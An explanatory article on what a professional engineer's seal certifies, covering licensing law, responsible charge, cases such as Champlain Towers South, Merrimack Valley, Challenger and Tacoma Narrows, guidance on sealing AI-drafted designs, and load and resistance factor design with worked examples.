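# Professional engineers' seals and personal sign-off under technical uncertainty

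## Why some designs need a licensed engineer's signature

A professional engineer's seal is a personal stamp, inked or digital, that a licensed engineer puts on a design document, along with a signature, to take professional responsibility for it. In many countries, builders may not start on certain structures until a named engineer has accepted that responsibility. In North America, the engineer does this by signing and sealing the documents. The engineer whose seal is on the final design is the engineer of record and remains accountable for it. In the United States, each state decides who may hold a seal and which documents need one.

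### From the drawing to the permit

One such document is the cover sheet of Morabito Consultants' *Champlain Towers South 40-Year Building Repair & Restoration* (2021), a set of structural repair drawings for a condominium tower in Surfside, Florida. Several people's initials appear on the sheet, but the sealing note names only the engineer Robert J. Miller, who signed and sealed the sheet digitally. Under the note, a printout does not count as sealed, and anyone using an electronic copy must verify the signature.

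People without a licence may do much of the work behind a sealed sheet. The usual limits on their work appear in the *Model Law* (2023), a template statute written for state legislatures by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of American licensing boards. Unlicensed staff may not make the final design decisions, and a licensed engineer must verify their work and have "responsible charge" of it, meaning direct control and personal supervision. The seal shows only the state, the engineer's name, the licence number and the words "professional engineer", which is enough for a stranger to find the signer on the board's published roster.

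Quite a few people who don't know the engineer depend on the signature. The owner pays for what is on the drawing, the contractor builds it, and the people who later live over the slab will probably never see the drawing. Before any of this happens, the sealed drawings go with a permit application to the building official, the local officer who enforces the building code. A code is a set of technical design rules, usually written by a professional body, that governments often give legal force. According to the Washington Association of Building Officials (WABO), the 2024 model code lets the official require a registered professional to prepare and stamp the design.

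The official must then check the documents to see whether the construction they describe complies with the code, according to *Commercial Plan Review* (2023), a Shums Coda Associates course for plan reviewers. In the town of South Prairie, for example, an official who issues a permit marks the drawings "APPROVED", keeps one set and returns the other, which must stay at the building site for inspection (South Prairie Municipal Code, *Section 107*, 2024).

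The duty to examine plans is meant to ensure compliance with the code, but it doesn't specify how thorough the examination must be. Recalculating every slab and column of a tower takes a structural engineering office, which a small town may not have. Surfside approved the Champlain Towers South project, but it had no such office when the original plans came in. The engineering firm Breiterman Jurado & Associates had prepared the structural drawings, dated 22 August 1979 according to Morabito Consultants' *Structural Field Survey Report* (2018). The town's building official was also working for several other municipalities, and his department relied heavily on a well-qualified but part-time inspector to vet the plans, according to the Miami Herald's *A lost 'Champlain' tower languishes in Surfside*.

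Part of the tower collapsed on 24 June 2021, two months after the date on the repair drawings, and 98 people died. Federal investigators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology hired an experienced structural design firm to check the original design against the code of its day, which nobody in Surfside seems to have done in 1979 (NIST, 2026). In some places the design provided less than half the strength the code required. Construction also contributed to the collapse, because the builders had set the top layer of reinforcing steel too deep in the slab and spaced the bars too widely near the columns. No surviving record settles whether the design engineer approved these changes. Heavy planters, later paving and corrosion reduced the safety margin further. But the weakness in the design was already in the drawings, and an official whose job was to look for such problems approved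 them. An approval stamp shows that a second person reviewed the design but not how thoroughly, so everyone who later depended on the design was relying mostly on the designers' own check.

### What it takes to get a licence

Because so much depends on one person's judgement, the state assesses that person before granting a licence. Under the 2023 Model Law, an applicant needs an engineering degree, either from an accredited programme or one that meets the council's own education standard. The applicant must also pass two examinations, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on its principles and practice, and complete four years of increasingly demanding work after the degree, normally under a licensed engineer's guidance. A master's degree cuts the four years to three, and a doctorate can cut them to two. The applicant must also be of good character and supply five references.

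The licence belongs to the individual, who cannot transfer it, and is valid only in the state that issued it, though other states have a shorter route for people who already hold one. A board may license someone simply as a "professional engineer", without naming a discipline. The engineer must then refuse jobs outside his or her competence, and the board can penalise those who misjudge it. The licence therefore certifies a general level of skill, not fitness to design the particular thing on the drawing. The board could hardly certify that for a new kind of thing, because examiners can only set questions on what engineers already know.

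### How licensing began

Punishing builders is far older than licensing them. *Professional Regulation*, a history by the membership body for licensed engineers, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), goes back to the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to be put to death if a house he built fell and killed its owner. Licensing instead keeps unqualified people from doing the work.

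Engineering licensure in the United States began as a response to inaccurate maps. Clarence Johnston became Wyoming's state engineer in 1903, when developers were rushing to claim water for irrigation. Each claim needed a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs, but untrained people were drawing many of them, and the errors made it hard for Johnston's staff to supervise the distribution of water. He and several colleagues wrote a bill requiring engineers and land surveyors to register with a state board of examiners. The legislature passed it in 1907 over the opposition of people who had benefited from the lack of standards, and Charles Bellamy received the first licence that August. *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, from the Texas Section of the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes mining permits rather than the irrigation claims described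 by the National Society of Professional Engineers. In both accounts, unqualified people were filing technical documents on which the state had to act.

Louisiana followed in 1908, and Florida and Illinois in 1915. By 1920 ten states had boards, but none accepted another's licences, so the Iowa board called the others together. The council that grew from that meeting ratified its first Model Law in 1932, when 29 states had licensing laws. Montana was the last state to pass one, in 1947. Disasters played a part in the spread. Mark Golden, then NSPE's executive director, wrote that in some states it took deaths from engineering failures to get a law passed (Golden (2017), in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*). Wyoming's reason was perhaps more general. An office that must act on technical documents it cannot redo needs some reason to trust the people who drew them.

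### Engineers who need no licence

Most American engineers are not licensed. NSPE counts more than 500,000 licensed engineers, about 28% of the 1.8 million working in the country. Many of the others work for manufacturers, whose employees most states exempt from licensing. According to an account that Golden repeats without quite endorsing, states granted the exemption to win industry's consent to the licensing laws, and legislatures have often widened it since. Federal engineers are also exempt, because federal courts have held that state licensing laws do not bind the federal government.

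The Texas exemption, in the Texas Occupations Code's *Employee of Private Corporation or Business Entity* (2001), covers a company and its full-time staff when they research, design, make or service the company's own products. The definition of a product includes "computer software, firmware, hardware, semiconductor devices". Someone who claims the exemption while posing as a qualified engineer loses it for ten years. An engineer who builds a manufactured item into a fixed structure may demand sealed plans from the maker, and the state board may require a licensed engineer's seal on certain products if necessary for public safety.

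There is some reason to treat products differently, because a manufacturer can test a dozen prototypes to failure before selling the first copy, while a bridge is usually built only once and then used by the public. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, had a more practical objection to ending the exemption. In *Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement from its public affairs arm, ASME offered to reconsider its support for the exemption if the great majority of boards made it easy to carry a licence from state to state, and asked that any repeal protect existing engineers' jobs. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) restates the society's position that every engineer in responsible charge of work that may affect public safety should have a licence. The Model Law also has no exemption for manufacturers, but in 2019 NSPE counted 53 states and territories that allowed exemptions of some kind.

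The case that reformers cite most is the gas accident in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, on 13 September 2018. A crew took an old cast-iron gas main out of service while the sensing lines that the pressure regulators relied on were still attached to it. As the pressure in the disused main fell, the regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into a network built for about half a pound per square inch. Fires and explosions damaged 131 structures, killed one person and put at least 21 in hospital. A field engineer without a licence had drawn up the plans. He told investigators that he had not looked at the drawings that showed the sensing lines, and another department held the maps. State law exempted public utilities from having a licensed engineer prepare or review such work, and company policy did not require it either.

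The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, concluded in *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) that a review by every department, along with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. This is a judgement about what would have happened, and it does not separate the effect of the seal from that of the review. A licensed engineer with the same incomplete maps could have missed the same lines. The argument for the seal has to be that a person who takes responsibility for the "accuracy and completeness" of plans, as the board puts it, has a strong reason to ask what is missing from them. That seems right to a degree, though the accident cannot show how large the effect is. Massachusetts ended its exemption for utilities, and NTSB (2019) urged the 31 states that still exempted natural gas projects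 to do the same.

### Law, code and guideline

Several kinds of rule apply in these cases, and some are more binding than others. A law, such as a state's licensing act, is a rule that a legislature enacts or that an agency issues under a legislature's authority. People who break a law face penalties.

A building code becomes law only when a government adopts it. The International Code Council (ICC), a private body, publishes the International Building Code, and South Prairie's town council adopted a section of it by ordinance after rewriting part of the text. Once a code is adopted, the building official may interpret it but may not waive it, according to ICC training material. Codes also incorporate other documents by reference. The 2024 residential code refers to 828 standards from 63 organisations, according to the City of Knoxville's *2024 COK building code update* (2024). Champlain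 Towers South was subject to the South Florida Building Code of 1979 and the concrete standard ACI 318-77, according to *The Champlain Towers South Collapse* (Fadden, Iodice and Klein, 2025).

A company can ignore a guideline without breaking the law. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, recommends that pipeline operators identify the risks of every change before they make it. Columbia Gas, the operator in the Merrimack Valley, did this for the one programme that federal regulations required, but not for its construction work. The Model Law is itself only advice to legislatures, and Kevin O'Beirne, an engineer who writes on professional practice, knows of no state that has adopted it in full (O'Beirne (2024), in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*).

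### Answering for a signature

Clients and injured members of the public can sue the engineer who signed a design for damages. O'Beirne stresses that professional liability falls on the individual who sealed the work, even though the firm takes the profit. The licensing board can also take away the licence of an engineer guilty of negligence, incompetence or misconduct, and an employer who pays for the defence cannot protect the engineer from the board's powers. Prosecutors can charge an engineer under general laws, such as those on manslaughter, because the crimes in the Model Law cover only people and firms that practise without authorisation.

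In all three, the accusers need a standard to measure the work against. For an ordinary concrete slab, that standard is accepted practice, much of which the code puts into numbers. An engineer who seals the design is mainly vouching that it meets that standard. NIST could report a strength shortfall of more than half, four decades later, because the 1979 rules specified a required strength. The investigators also traced part of the thin margin to limitations in those rules, so even a design that complied could have been criticized.

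Engineers also design things that no code covers, such as an unusually long span, an untried material or a new kind of machine. Owners and officials still want a signature on the drawings, and the law may require one. This raises the question of what the engineer is vouching for when accepted practice does not yet exist.

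## What an engineer asserts by sealing a design

An engineer who seals a drawing makes one claim about who controlled the work and another about its quality. Licensing boards have written much more about control, probably because a board can find out who supervised a design without redoing it. Either claim can be true when the other is false. For example, a drawing may be sound even though no engineer supervised it.

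### What must come before the seal

The Model Law defines responsible charge in only one line. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), a companion text that boards can adopt as regulations, set four conditions for it, all of which the engineer must meet and document. The client must have brought the job to the engineer or the engineer's firm. The engineer must have supervised the preparation of the documents and contributed to them before they were complete. The engineer must have reviewed the final versions. The engineer must also have had the authority to make any necessary changes, and have made them. An engineer who meets these requirements may supervise from another city.

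The condition about the client rules out an old arrangement in which an unlicensed designer sells a job, draws it up and then pays an engineer for a stamp. The condition about timing probably matters more. An engineer who first sees a design when it is finished can correct mistakes in the documents, but has had no say in which loads to assume or which alternatives to reject. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires supervision to be a "continuous process" throughout the development of the work.

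Alabama goes further than the Model Law by including legal responsibility for the work in its definition of responsible charge (Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, *Definitions*, 2025). The engineer must have made the technical decisions and exercised professional judgement on every engineering matter in the documents, so that a client can reasonably presume that the engineer he hired provided the service. The same regulation gives some idea of where judgement begins. A technician who tests materials by a written standard and only compares the result with a specified figure is not practising engineering, but someone who tries to determine how much load a building can carry is practising it, unless he only looks for visible problems.

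### What the seal claims, and to whom

Under the Model Rules, the engineer seals final documents presented to a client or a public agency, to certify that he or she did the work or had responsible charge of it. Taken literally, this certifies who controlled the work, not whether the slab is thick enough. A separate rule of conduct addresses quality by allowing engineers to seal only documents that conform to accepted engineering standards and safeguard the public. A building official who sees the seal can therefore infer that the engineer believes the design meets those standards, because sealing it otherwise would be misconduct. Preliminary drawings need no seal if they carry a warning in large bold letters that they are not for construction.

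In Alabama, an engineer who seals the final documents signifies compliance with both the definition of responsible charge and the board's code of ethics, and accepts responsibility for that compliance.

Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Signing and sealing of documents*, the seal indicates that the engineer gave "regular and effective supervision" to the people whose work affected the quality of the result. It also signifies that the engineer takes professional responsibility based on the accepted standards of practice in place when he or she sealed the documents. The engineer does not promise that the design will meet standards that reflect what the profession learns later. Under a rule like this, it is fair to judge a 1979 drawing by the practice of 1979, which is roughly how NIST's investigators tested the design of Champlain Towers South.

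The New Jersey wording is hard to apply to new technology because it depends on accepted standards existing on the day of sealing. But standards "of practice" cover more than codes. They can include careful engineers' habits of testing, checking and recording their assumptions, which also apply to a structure nobody has built before. An engineer who seals the design of such a structure can claim to have followed those habits, but that is a much weaker claim than showing that the design exceeds a required strength.

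Clients and lenders often ask an engineer to "certify" that a building is safe or that a contractor has finished it according to the plans. A regulation of Alabama's licensing board defines a certification as a signed, sealed and dated statement that the engineer performed the services based on knowledge and information and by commonly accepted procedures. Under the regulation, a certification "is not a guaranty or warranty, either expressed or implied", although in ordinary speech "certify" is close to "guarantee".

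Engineers can control how carefully they work, but they cannot see all the soil under a foundation or make a contractor put the steel where the drawing shows it. If certifying meant guaranteeing, an engineer would have to pay for a failure that no competent colleague would have prevented. The standard of care is the level of skill and diligence the law expects, and in Alabama it is the skill that other members of the profession ordinarily use in similar circumstances, at the same time and in the same locality. Professional liability policies generally cover negligence and commonly exclude guarantees. An engineer who signs a lender's form promising a flawless building may therefore have no insurance for that promise, which would also make it worth little to the lender.

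### Several seals on one drawing

A large building usually needs several engineers, and a single sheet may show the work of more than one. Under the Model Rules, two or more engineers may seal the same title page if a note under each seal names the subject that engineer answers for. The engineers responsible for each later sheet seal that sheet. One engineer may coordinate the whole project, as long as the person responsible for each technical part has sealed it. New Jersey likewise requires each professional to sign with a clear reference to their own work.

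These notes only work if together they cover everything. If one engineer's note reads "foundations" and another's reads "steel frame", neither clearly covers the bolts that hold the frame to the foundations, and each engineer may believe that the other designed them. Some states address this with a default. Under the Iowa Administrative Code (2025), the seal implies responsibility for the entire submission unless the accompanying information clearly identifies a smaller area, and Missouri has a similar default. An engineer who wants to take responsibility for less must say so in writing, where the other engineers and the building official can see it.

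Under the Model Rules, anyone who revises a sealed document must describe and date the revision, and if a different engineer makes the change, that engineer must sign and seal it. A digital signature must become invalid if anyone alters the document's data. Without these rules, an engineer could be held responsible for a change somebody else made, such as thinning a beam.

### Sealing work that someone else began

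When an engineer dies, changes jobs or quarrels with a client partway through a design, someone else often has to finish it. The Supreme Court of Missouri considered the limits of this practice in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008).

In 2001 Landmark Builders hired an architect, Allen McInnis, to design a warehouse and office in Independence. The city's planning commission rejected the plans. McInnis revised them, billed Landmark an extra $17,000 and refused to seal anything until it paid. Landmark hired the engineer Bruce Bird instead. Bird did structural calculations, worked out how to handle storm water, revised the roof structure and moved a doorway. He then sealed every page, including pages that were largely McInnis's work. McInnis complained to the licensing board. Nobody alleged that the plans were substandard, but the board suspended Bird for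 three years, followed by a year of probation, because he had not personally supervised McInnis.

The court reversed the decision. The Missouri statute covers documents "prepared" by the engineer, and the judges held that preparing a document does not mean drafting it from scratch, since otherwise no engineer could copy a standard detail from a textbook. They read the supervision requirement as protecting the public from unlicensed people's mistakes, so it did not apply to a licensed architect. Bird had reviewed the whole set thoroughly, and nothing in the record suggested that he had skipped any necessary recalculation. Because he had not marked off his own changes, he had taken responsibility for the whole set. The court also criticized the board's motives rather sharply. The board's lawyer had argued at the disciplinary hearing that the case had ruined McInnis's career, and the judges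 replied that licensing exists to protect the public, not the licensees.

Missouri adopted a rule for successor engineers in 2003, before the ruling but too late to apply to Bird. The Model Rules contain almost the same text. Missouri's rule applies when the original engineer is unavailable, when someone adapts a standard design to a new site, or when the plans carry the seal of an engineer from another state. The successor must perform all the professional services, which includes building a complete file of design criteria, calculations and code research and making any necessary changes. The successor does not have to redo non-professional work, such as drafting. If anyone challenges the seal, the successor must prove that he or she performed all the professional services.

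Bird might have fared worse in New Jersey, where the rule forbids engineers to seal documents that another person prepared unless they directed and supervised the work. Its text makes no exception for documents prepared by a licensed engineer. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion, quotes the society's position that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without any part in the design, does not amount to responsible charge. Bird did his own calculations and changed the structure, so he did more than review. Still, the Missouri judges cared mainly about whether a competent person had checked everything and would answer for it, while NSPE also wants that person to have been present when the decisions were made. The Missouri approach seems adequate when the finished plans contain everything a checker needs, but it is weaker when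 the drawings omit an important assumption.

### Sealing without review

The Missouri court contrasted Bird with the engineers in an earlier case over the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. Those engineers had sealed their documents but failed to review the shop drawings, the detailed drawings that a steel fabricator's employees had prepared. An appeals court upheld the discipline against them.

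Boards also punish engineers for sealing work they haven't reviewed, even when nothing has collapsed. A building official may rely on the seal, so a design can receive two approvals without anyone having checked it. The seal is also a false statement, because the engineer has certified control over work that he or she never controlled.

A board that can suspend a licence for the act of sealing itself doesn't have to wait for a collapse or a lawsuit. The Missouri court regarded personal liability as an extra incentive for engineers to ensure the quality of their work, but most bad drawings never cause a collapse, because real loads are usually lower than the design loads. The failures that do occur can take a long time, as at Champlain Towers South, which stood for about four decades. An engineer who sells stamps for a few hundred dollars each could well be retired or dead before anyone sues.

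None of these rules sets a minimum number of hours or calculations for a proper review. The engineer has to judge how much checking is enough, and a disciplinary panel may later reassess that judgment.

### Designs drafted by AI

AI programs have made this question more pressing because they can produce plausible plans faster than anyone can check them. An NSPE ethics opinion, listed among the new cases in NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025), concerns "Engineer A," who used AI for two jobs at the same groundwater site. For a report on a contaminant, the engineer gathered the information, had the software write a draft, and checked the key facts against journal articles. For the design documents, the engineer gave the plans a cursory review and made a few adjustments for the site. The client then found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

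NSPE's ethics board found that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, much as if an intern had drafted it. But it criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The board also found that the engineer had not maintained responsible charge of the plans. It accepted the use of the AI tool but considered it unethical to seal the tool's output after only a glance. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI, though it advised engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a large part.

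Other engineering bodies agree that the human signer stays responsible:

| Body | Position on AI-drafted work |
|---|---|
| American Society of Civil Engineers, in ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) | AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement, and nobody can hold it accountable |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | AI is a software tool; engineers should review its output and answer for whatever they seal |
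| NCEES, in a position statement adopted in 2025 | Engineers must check AI output independently, and the results should be verifiable, with documented methods, data and assumptions |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its guidelines on AI | Engineers must control the inputs and be able to reproduce the output without AI |

Little of this is binding law. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent engineers the NCEES statement with a covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), explaining that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule. Woolston's *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros* (2026) reports that a New Jersey legislative committee advanced a bill in May 2026 for a model policy on generative AI in the licensed professions.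 The agenda in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) included motions to redraft the sections of the 2023 Model Law that define "signature" and "seal", but no listed topic named AI or responsible charge. NSPE also wants the people who build AI systems that affect public safety to meet licensing standards.

The hard case is a design whose reasoning the engineer cannot retrace. North Carolina comes closest to addressing it, by requiring that the engineer be able to understand the results fully and reproduce them independently. For simple work this is easy. Suppose a program proposes a steel beam to span $L = 6$ metres under a uniform load of $w = 10$ kilonewtons per metre. If the beam rests freely on its two ends, the largest bending moment in it is

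$$M = \frac{wL^2}{8} = \frac{10 \times 6^2}{8} = 45 \text{ kN·m},$$

and the engineer can look up whether the proposed beam can resist that much, then check how far it will sag. It doesn't matter why the program chose this beam. Engineers have long taken suggestions from junior staff and manufacturers' catalogues on the same terms.

An optimisation program, though, might search a hundred thousand roof truss layouts and return one that no engineer would have thought of. Nobody could repeat that search by hand, so on a strict reading of "reproduce" the engineer could not seal the result. But the engineer could calculate the force in every member of the chosen truss and show that each member is strong enough. It seems more sensible to read the North Carolina rule as requiring this kind of independent proof, which is closer to what NCEES asks for. On either reading, the engineer could not seal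 a result that rests on the program alone, such as a prediction of how far an unusual soil will settle when no other method gives an answer.

Omissions need a separate check, because checking the beams on a drawing will not reveal that one is missing. In NSPE's case, the most serious defects were things the software had left out. The engineer needs a list of what the design must contain, preferably written before seeing the output. Under NSPE's opinion, the engineer should similarly set guidelines and constraints for the program, as one would for an intern. An engineer who does this, and who can confirm every result that matters for safety by another method, can reasonably claim responsible charge without knowing how the program arrived at its answer. The checking may well take up much of the time the program saved, which will tempt people to skip it.

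### Refusing to sign

An engineer who is worried about a design can refuse to seal it. If the builder needs a sealed drawing to get a permit, that refusal can in principle stop the project. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a famous test of this power, although the document at issue was a contractor's written recommendation to launch, not a sealed drawing.

Allan McDonald directed the solid rocket motor project at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's boosters, and was its senior representative at the launch site in Florida. Each booster came in segments, with rubber O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. The joints opened slightly at ignition, and the rubber had to spring back at once to fill the gap, which cold rubber does slowly. In Thiokol's bench tests, O-ring material at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with the metal as the gap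 widened. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) in January 1985, also had the worst leakage of soot past the seals.

On the evening before the launch, with the O-rings likely to be at about 29°F (−2°C), Thiokol's engineers recommended in a teleconference that NASA not launch below 53°F. NASA managers objected that the O-rings had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the data proved nothing about temperature. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and reversed the recommendation. NASA then wanted the new recommendation in writing. McDonald was expected to sign but refused, arguing among other things that Thiokol had qualified the motor only down to 40°F (4°C). Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president in Utah,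 signed instead and faxed the page to NASA. In it, he acknowledged that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the January 1985 flight and would take longer to seat, and he recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

The evidence on temperature was stronger than anyone showed that night. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, counted every earlier flight, including those with no damage. Heat had damaged O-rings on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' original recommendation or continued opposition. Kilminster's page had gone to the NASA managers in charge of the boosters, who did not tell those officials about the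 dispute.

McDonald's refusal failed because Thiokol could replace his signature within the hour and because nobody told the officials with the final say about the dispute. Licensing rules deal with only part of this. A replacement engineer must have had responsible charge of the work, so an owner cannot hand the drawings to just anyone willing to seal them. But a senior manager who had run the programme for years might well meet that test, and a successor can qualify by redoing the analysis. Landmark Builders replaced McInnis, who would not sign, and the Missouri court saw nothing wrong with it. McInnis was holding out for a fee, but a planning commission that received only Bird's drawings could not have known whether the refusal was over money or safety.

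The Model Rules require engineers to do more than refuse to sign. If someone overrules an engineer's professional judgement in a way that endangers the public, the engineer must notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". For a building, this would often be the official who issues the permit. The owner may still look for another engineer to sign, but an official who has been warned has a reason to ask why the name on the drawings has changed, and has the power to stop the work.

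## How design codes handle uncertainty, and what they leave out

An engineer who seals a building design cannot know how heavily people will load its floors in thirty years, or exactly how strong each beam from the mill will be. Design codes set safety margins in advance to allow for this uncertainty. In a retrospective on American load rules, NIST wrote that code writers have to answer "How safe is safe enough?" for society as a whole. The engineer then applies these margins, usually without calculating any probability.

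### Load and resistance factors

Structural engineers long relied on a single factor of safety, the ratio of calculated strength to calculated load. A common value for steel was 1.67. Load and resistance factor design splits that number up. Each type of load gets its own multiplier, depending on how unpredictable it is, and the calculated strength gets a reduction. Theodore Galambos and his associates at Washington University in St Louis developed the method for steel buildings in a project sponsored by steel producers, according to Pinkham and Hansell, in *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings*. The rule is

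$$\phi R_n \ge \sum_i \gamma_i Q_i,$$

where each $Q_i$ is a load and $\gamma_i$ is its load factor. $R_n$ is the nominal strength, which the design formula gives for the specified dimensions and grade of steel, and $\phi$ is the resistance factor.

Suppose a steel hanger holds up part of a floor. The dead load, meaning the weight of the structure itself, is 100 kilonewtons (kN). The live load, from people and furniture, is 80 kN. The factors are 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load, because an engineer can calculate the weight of a slab much better than the size of a future crowd. The factored load is

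$$1.2 \times 100 + 1.6 \times 80 = 248 \text{ kN}.$$

The resistance factor of 0.9 allows for a hanger that is weaker than the formula predicts, so the nominal strength must be at least 248 / 0.9, or about 276 kN.

The engineer repeats this for several combinations of loads and designs for the worst. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) uses a wind combination from the current American load standard, which is 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.0 times the live load plus 1.0 times the wind load. The live load gets a smaller factor here because the heaviest crowd and the worst storm are unlikely to occur together. If the design storm adds 50 kN to the hanger, this combination comes to 250 kN and narrowly governs.

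Using separate factors for dead and live load changes how much steel each member needs. Take two hangers that each carry 180 kN in total. The required strength is about 249 kN if 160 kN of that is dead load, and about 311 kN if 160 kN is live load. The old factor of 1.67 would have required 301 kN for both, which was wasteful for the first hanger and slightly too low for the second.

### The reliability index

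Behind the factors is a measure called the reliability index, the distance between average strength and average load, counted in standard deviations of the difference between them. If strength $R$ and load $Q$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the index is

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Q^2}},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. The hanger fails when the load exceeds the strength, and the probability of that is $\Phi(-\beta)$, the area under the normal curve more than $\beta$ standard deviations below the mean.

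With purely illustrative figures, let the mean strength be 300 kN with a standard deviation of 30, and the mean load 180 kN with a standard deviation of 27. Then

$$\beta = \frac{300 - 180}{\sqrt{30^2 + 27^2}} = \frac{120}{40.4} \approx 3.0,$$

which gives a failure probability of about 0.15%. Now suppose that wind reaches the hanger by a route the engineer never considered and raises the mean load by 40%, to 252 kN. Even if the scatter stays the same, the index falls to 48 / 40.4, or about 1.2, and the failure probability rises to about 12%. The hanger is now some eighty times as likely to fail, but the calculation the engineer sealed is unchanged, and every line of it is still arithmetically correct.

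*Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a paper on the steel method, reports that in practice the index usually lies between 2 and 6, and that each extra unit cuts the probability of failure very roughly tenfold. The paper estimates a beam's mean strength by multiplying the nominal strength by three ratios, for the accuracy of the design formula, the quality of the material and the precision of fabrication. Each ratio has its own scatter, and the three scatters combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. This allows for some error in the engineers' models, but researchers can only measure a formula's accuracy on the kinds of member they have tested, so the estimate gives little information about much larger members.

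### Calibration to existing practice

The target values of the index came from existing practice rather than a new decision about how much risk to accept. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues, 1980) set out load factors for all the common building materials. The subtitle of a companion paper, *Probability Based Load Criteria: Assessment of Current Design Practice* (Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues, 1982), describes the approach. The researchers collected statistics on loads and strengths and calculated the index for members that satisfied the existing codes. They then chose targets close to the typical results, and factors that would reproduce those targets. The targets were about 3.0 for dead and live load, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes.

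When the hanger's live load is three times its dead load, say 135 kN and 45 kN, the new method requires a strength of (1.2 × 45 + 1.6 × 135) / 0.9 = 300 kN, compared with 301 kN under the old factor of safety.

This was a reasonable way to start, since properly designed buildings rarely fell down and nobody had a better measure of what the public would tolerate. But it means the margin is known to be adequate only for structures like those in the sample. A new structural form may be designed with the same factors and satisfy the same inequality without the track record that justified them.

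The computed probabilities also leave out gross human error. The statistics describe members that engineers designed correctly and contractors built more or less as drawn, so they don't account for a forgotten load or a missing bolt. *Liability of Engineers for Structural Design Errors* (Peck and Hoch, 1985) reports that the walkways at the Kansas City Hyatt failed at 53% of the minimum load capacity that local codes required. Parts of Champlain Towers South had less than half the required strength. Ordinary random variation did not cause either shortfall. A failure probability of 0.15% is therefore useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't predict how many hangers will fail. Engineers have to catch gross errors in other ways, mainly by checking and inspection.

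### How long new knowledge takes to reach a code

A new finding normally has to be published and accepted by the profession before it enters design codes and undergraduate courses, as Peck and Hoch describe. There is then a further delay because the International Building Code comes out every three years, the American load standard comes out about every six, and each state or city chooses when to adopt a new edition. After the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, Los Angeles adopted some practices that did not become standard in San Francisco until about 1950, according to Reis and Bonowitz's *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, a study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

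The history of Californian steel frames shows how long research can take to reach design rules. Three papers from 1965 reported that steel frames could bend a long way without breaking. The state's structural engineers based rules on those papers in their 1968 recommendations, and the Uniform Building Code, then the model code of the western states, adopted the rules in 1970, five years after the papers appeared. A 1972 finding about the part of the column between the beams entered the engineers' recommendations three years later.

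Discouraging results took much longer to enter the code. Researchers saw welds break in the same kind of frame in 1969, but the code did not change until 1994, within months of an earthquake that broke such welds in real buildings. Committees seem to have quickly adopted findings that allowed more construction or came with visible damage to buildings, while other warnings could wait for decades.

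### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State failed because of an effect that the accepted calculation left out. In the 1930s, bridge engineers treated wind as a steady sideways push. Leon Moisseiff, the consultant who designed the bridge's superstructure, had helped develop a theory showing that the cables of a long suspension bridge take up much of this push, so the deck could be slimmer than engineers had thought. The deck at Tacoma was only 12 metres wide on a main span of 853 metres, with solid side girders 2.4 metres deep. State engineers had earlier proposed trusses about three times as deep, at greater cost.

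The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 68 km/h. The engineers Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff investigated for the federal government and found that the bridge could safely resist the static forces that designers normally considered, including wind. The twisting of its deck destroyed it. As the deck twisted, it met the wind at a different angle, which changed the wind's force and increased the twist, so a steady wind could add energy to the deck with every cycle of twisting. More accurate statistics on wind pressure would not have helped, because the load depended on how the bridge was moving.

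The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had rippled visibly since construction, so the problem was known before the collapse, and drivers even came to enjoy the motion. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, was testing models to find a way to stop the motion and had proposed changes to the girders only days before the bridge collapsed.

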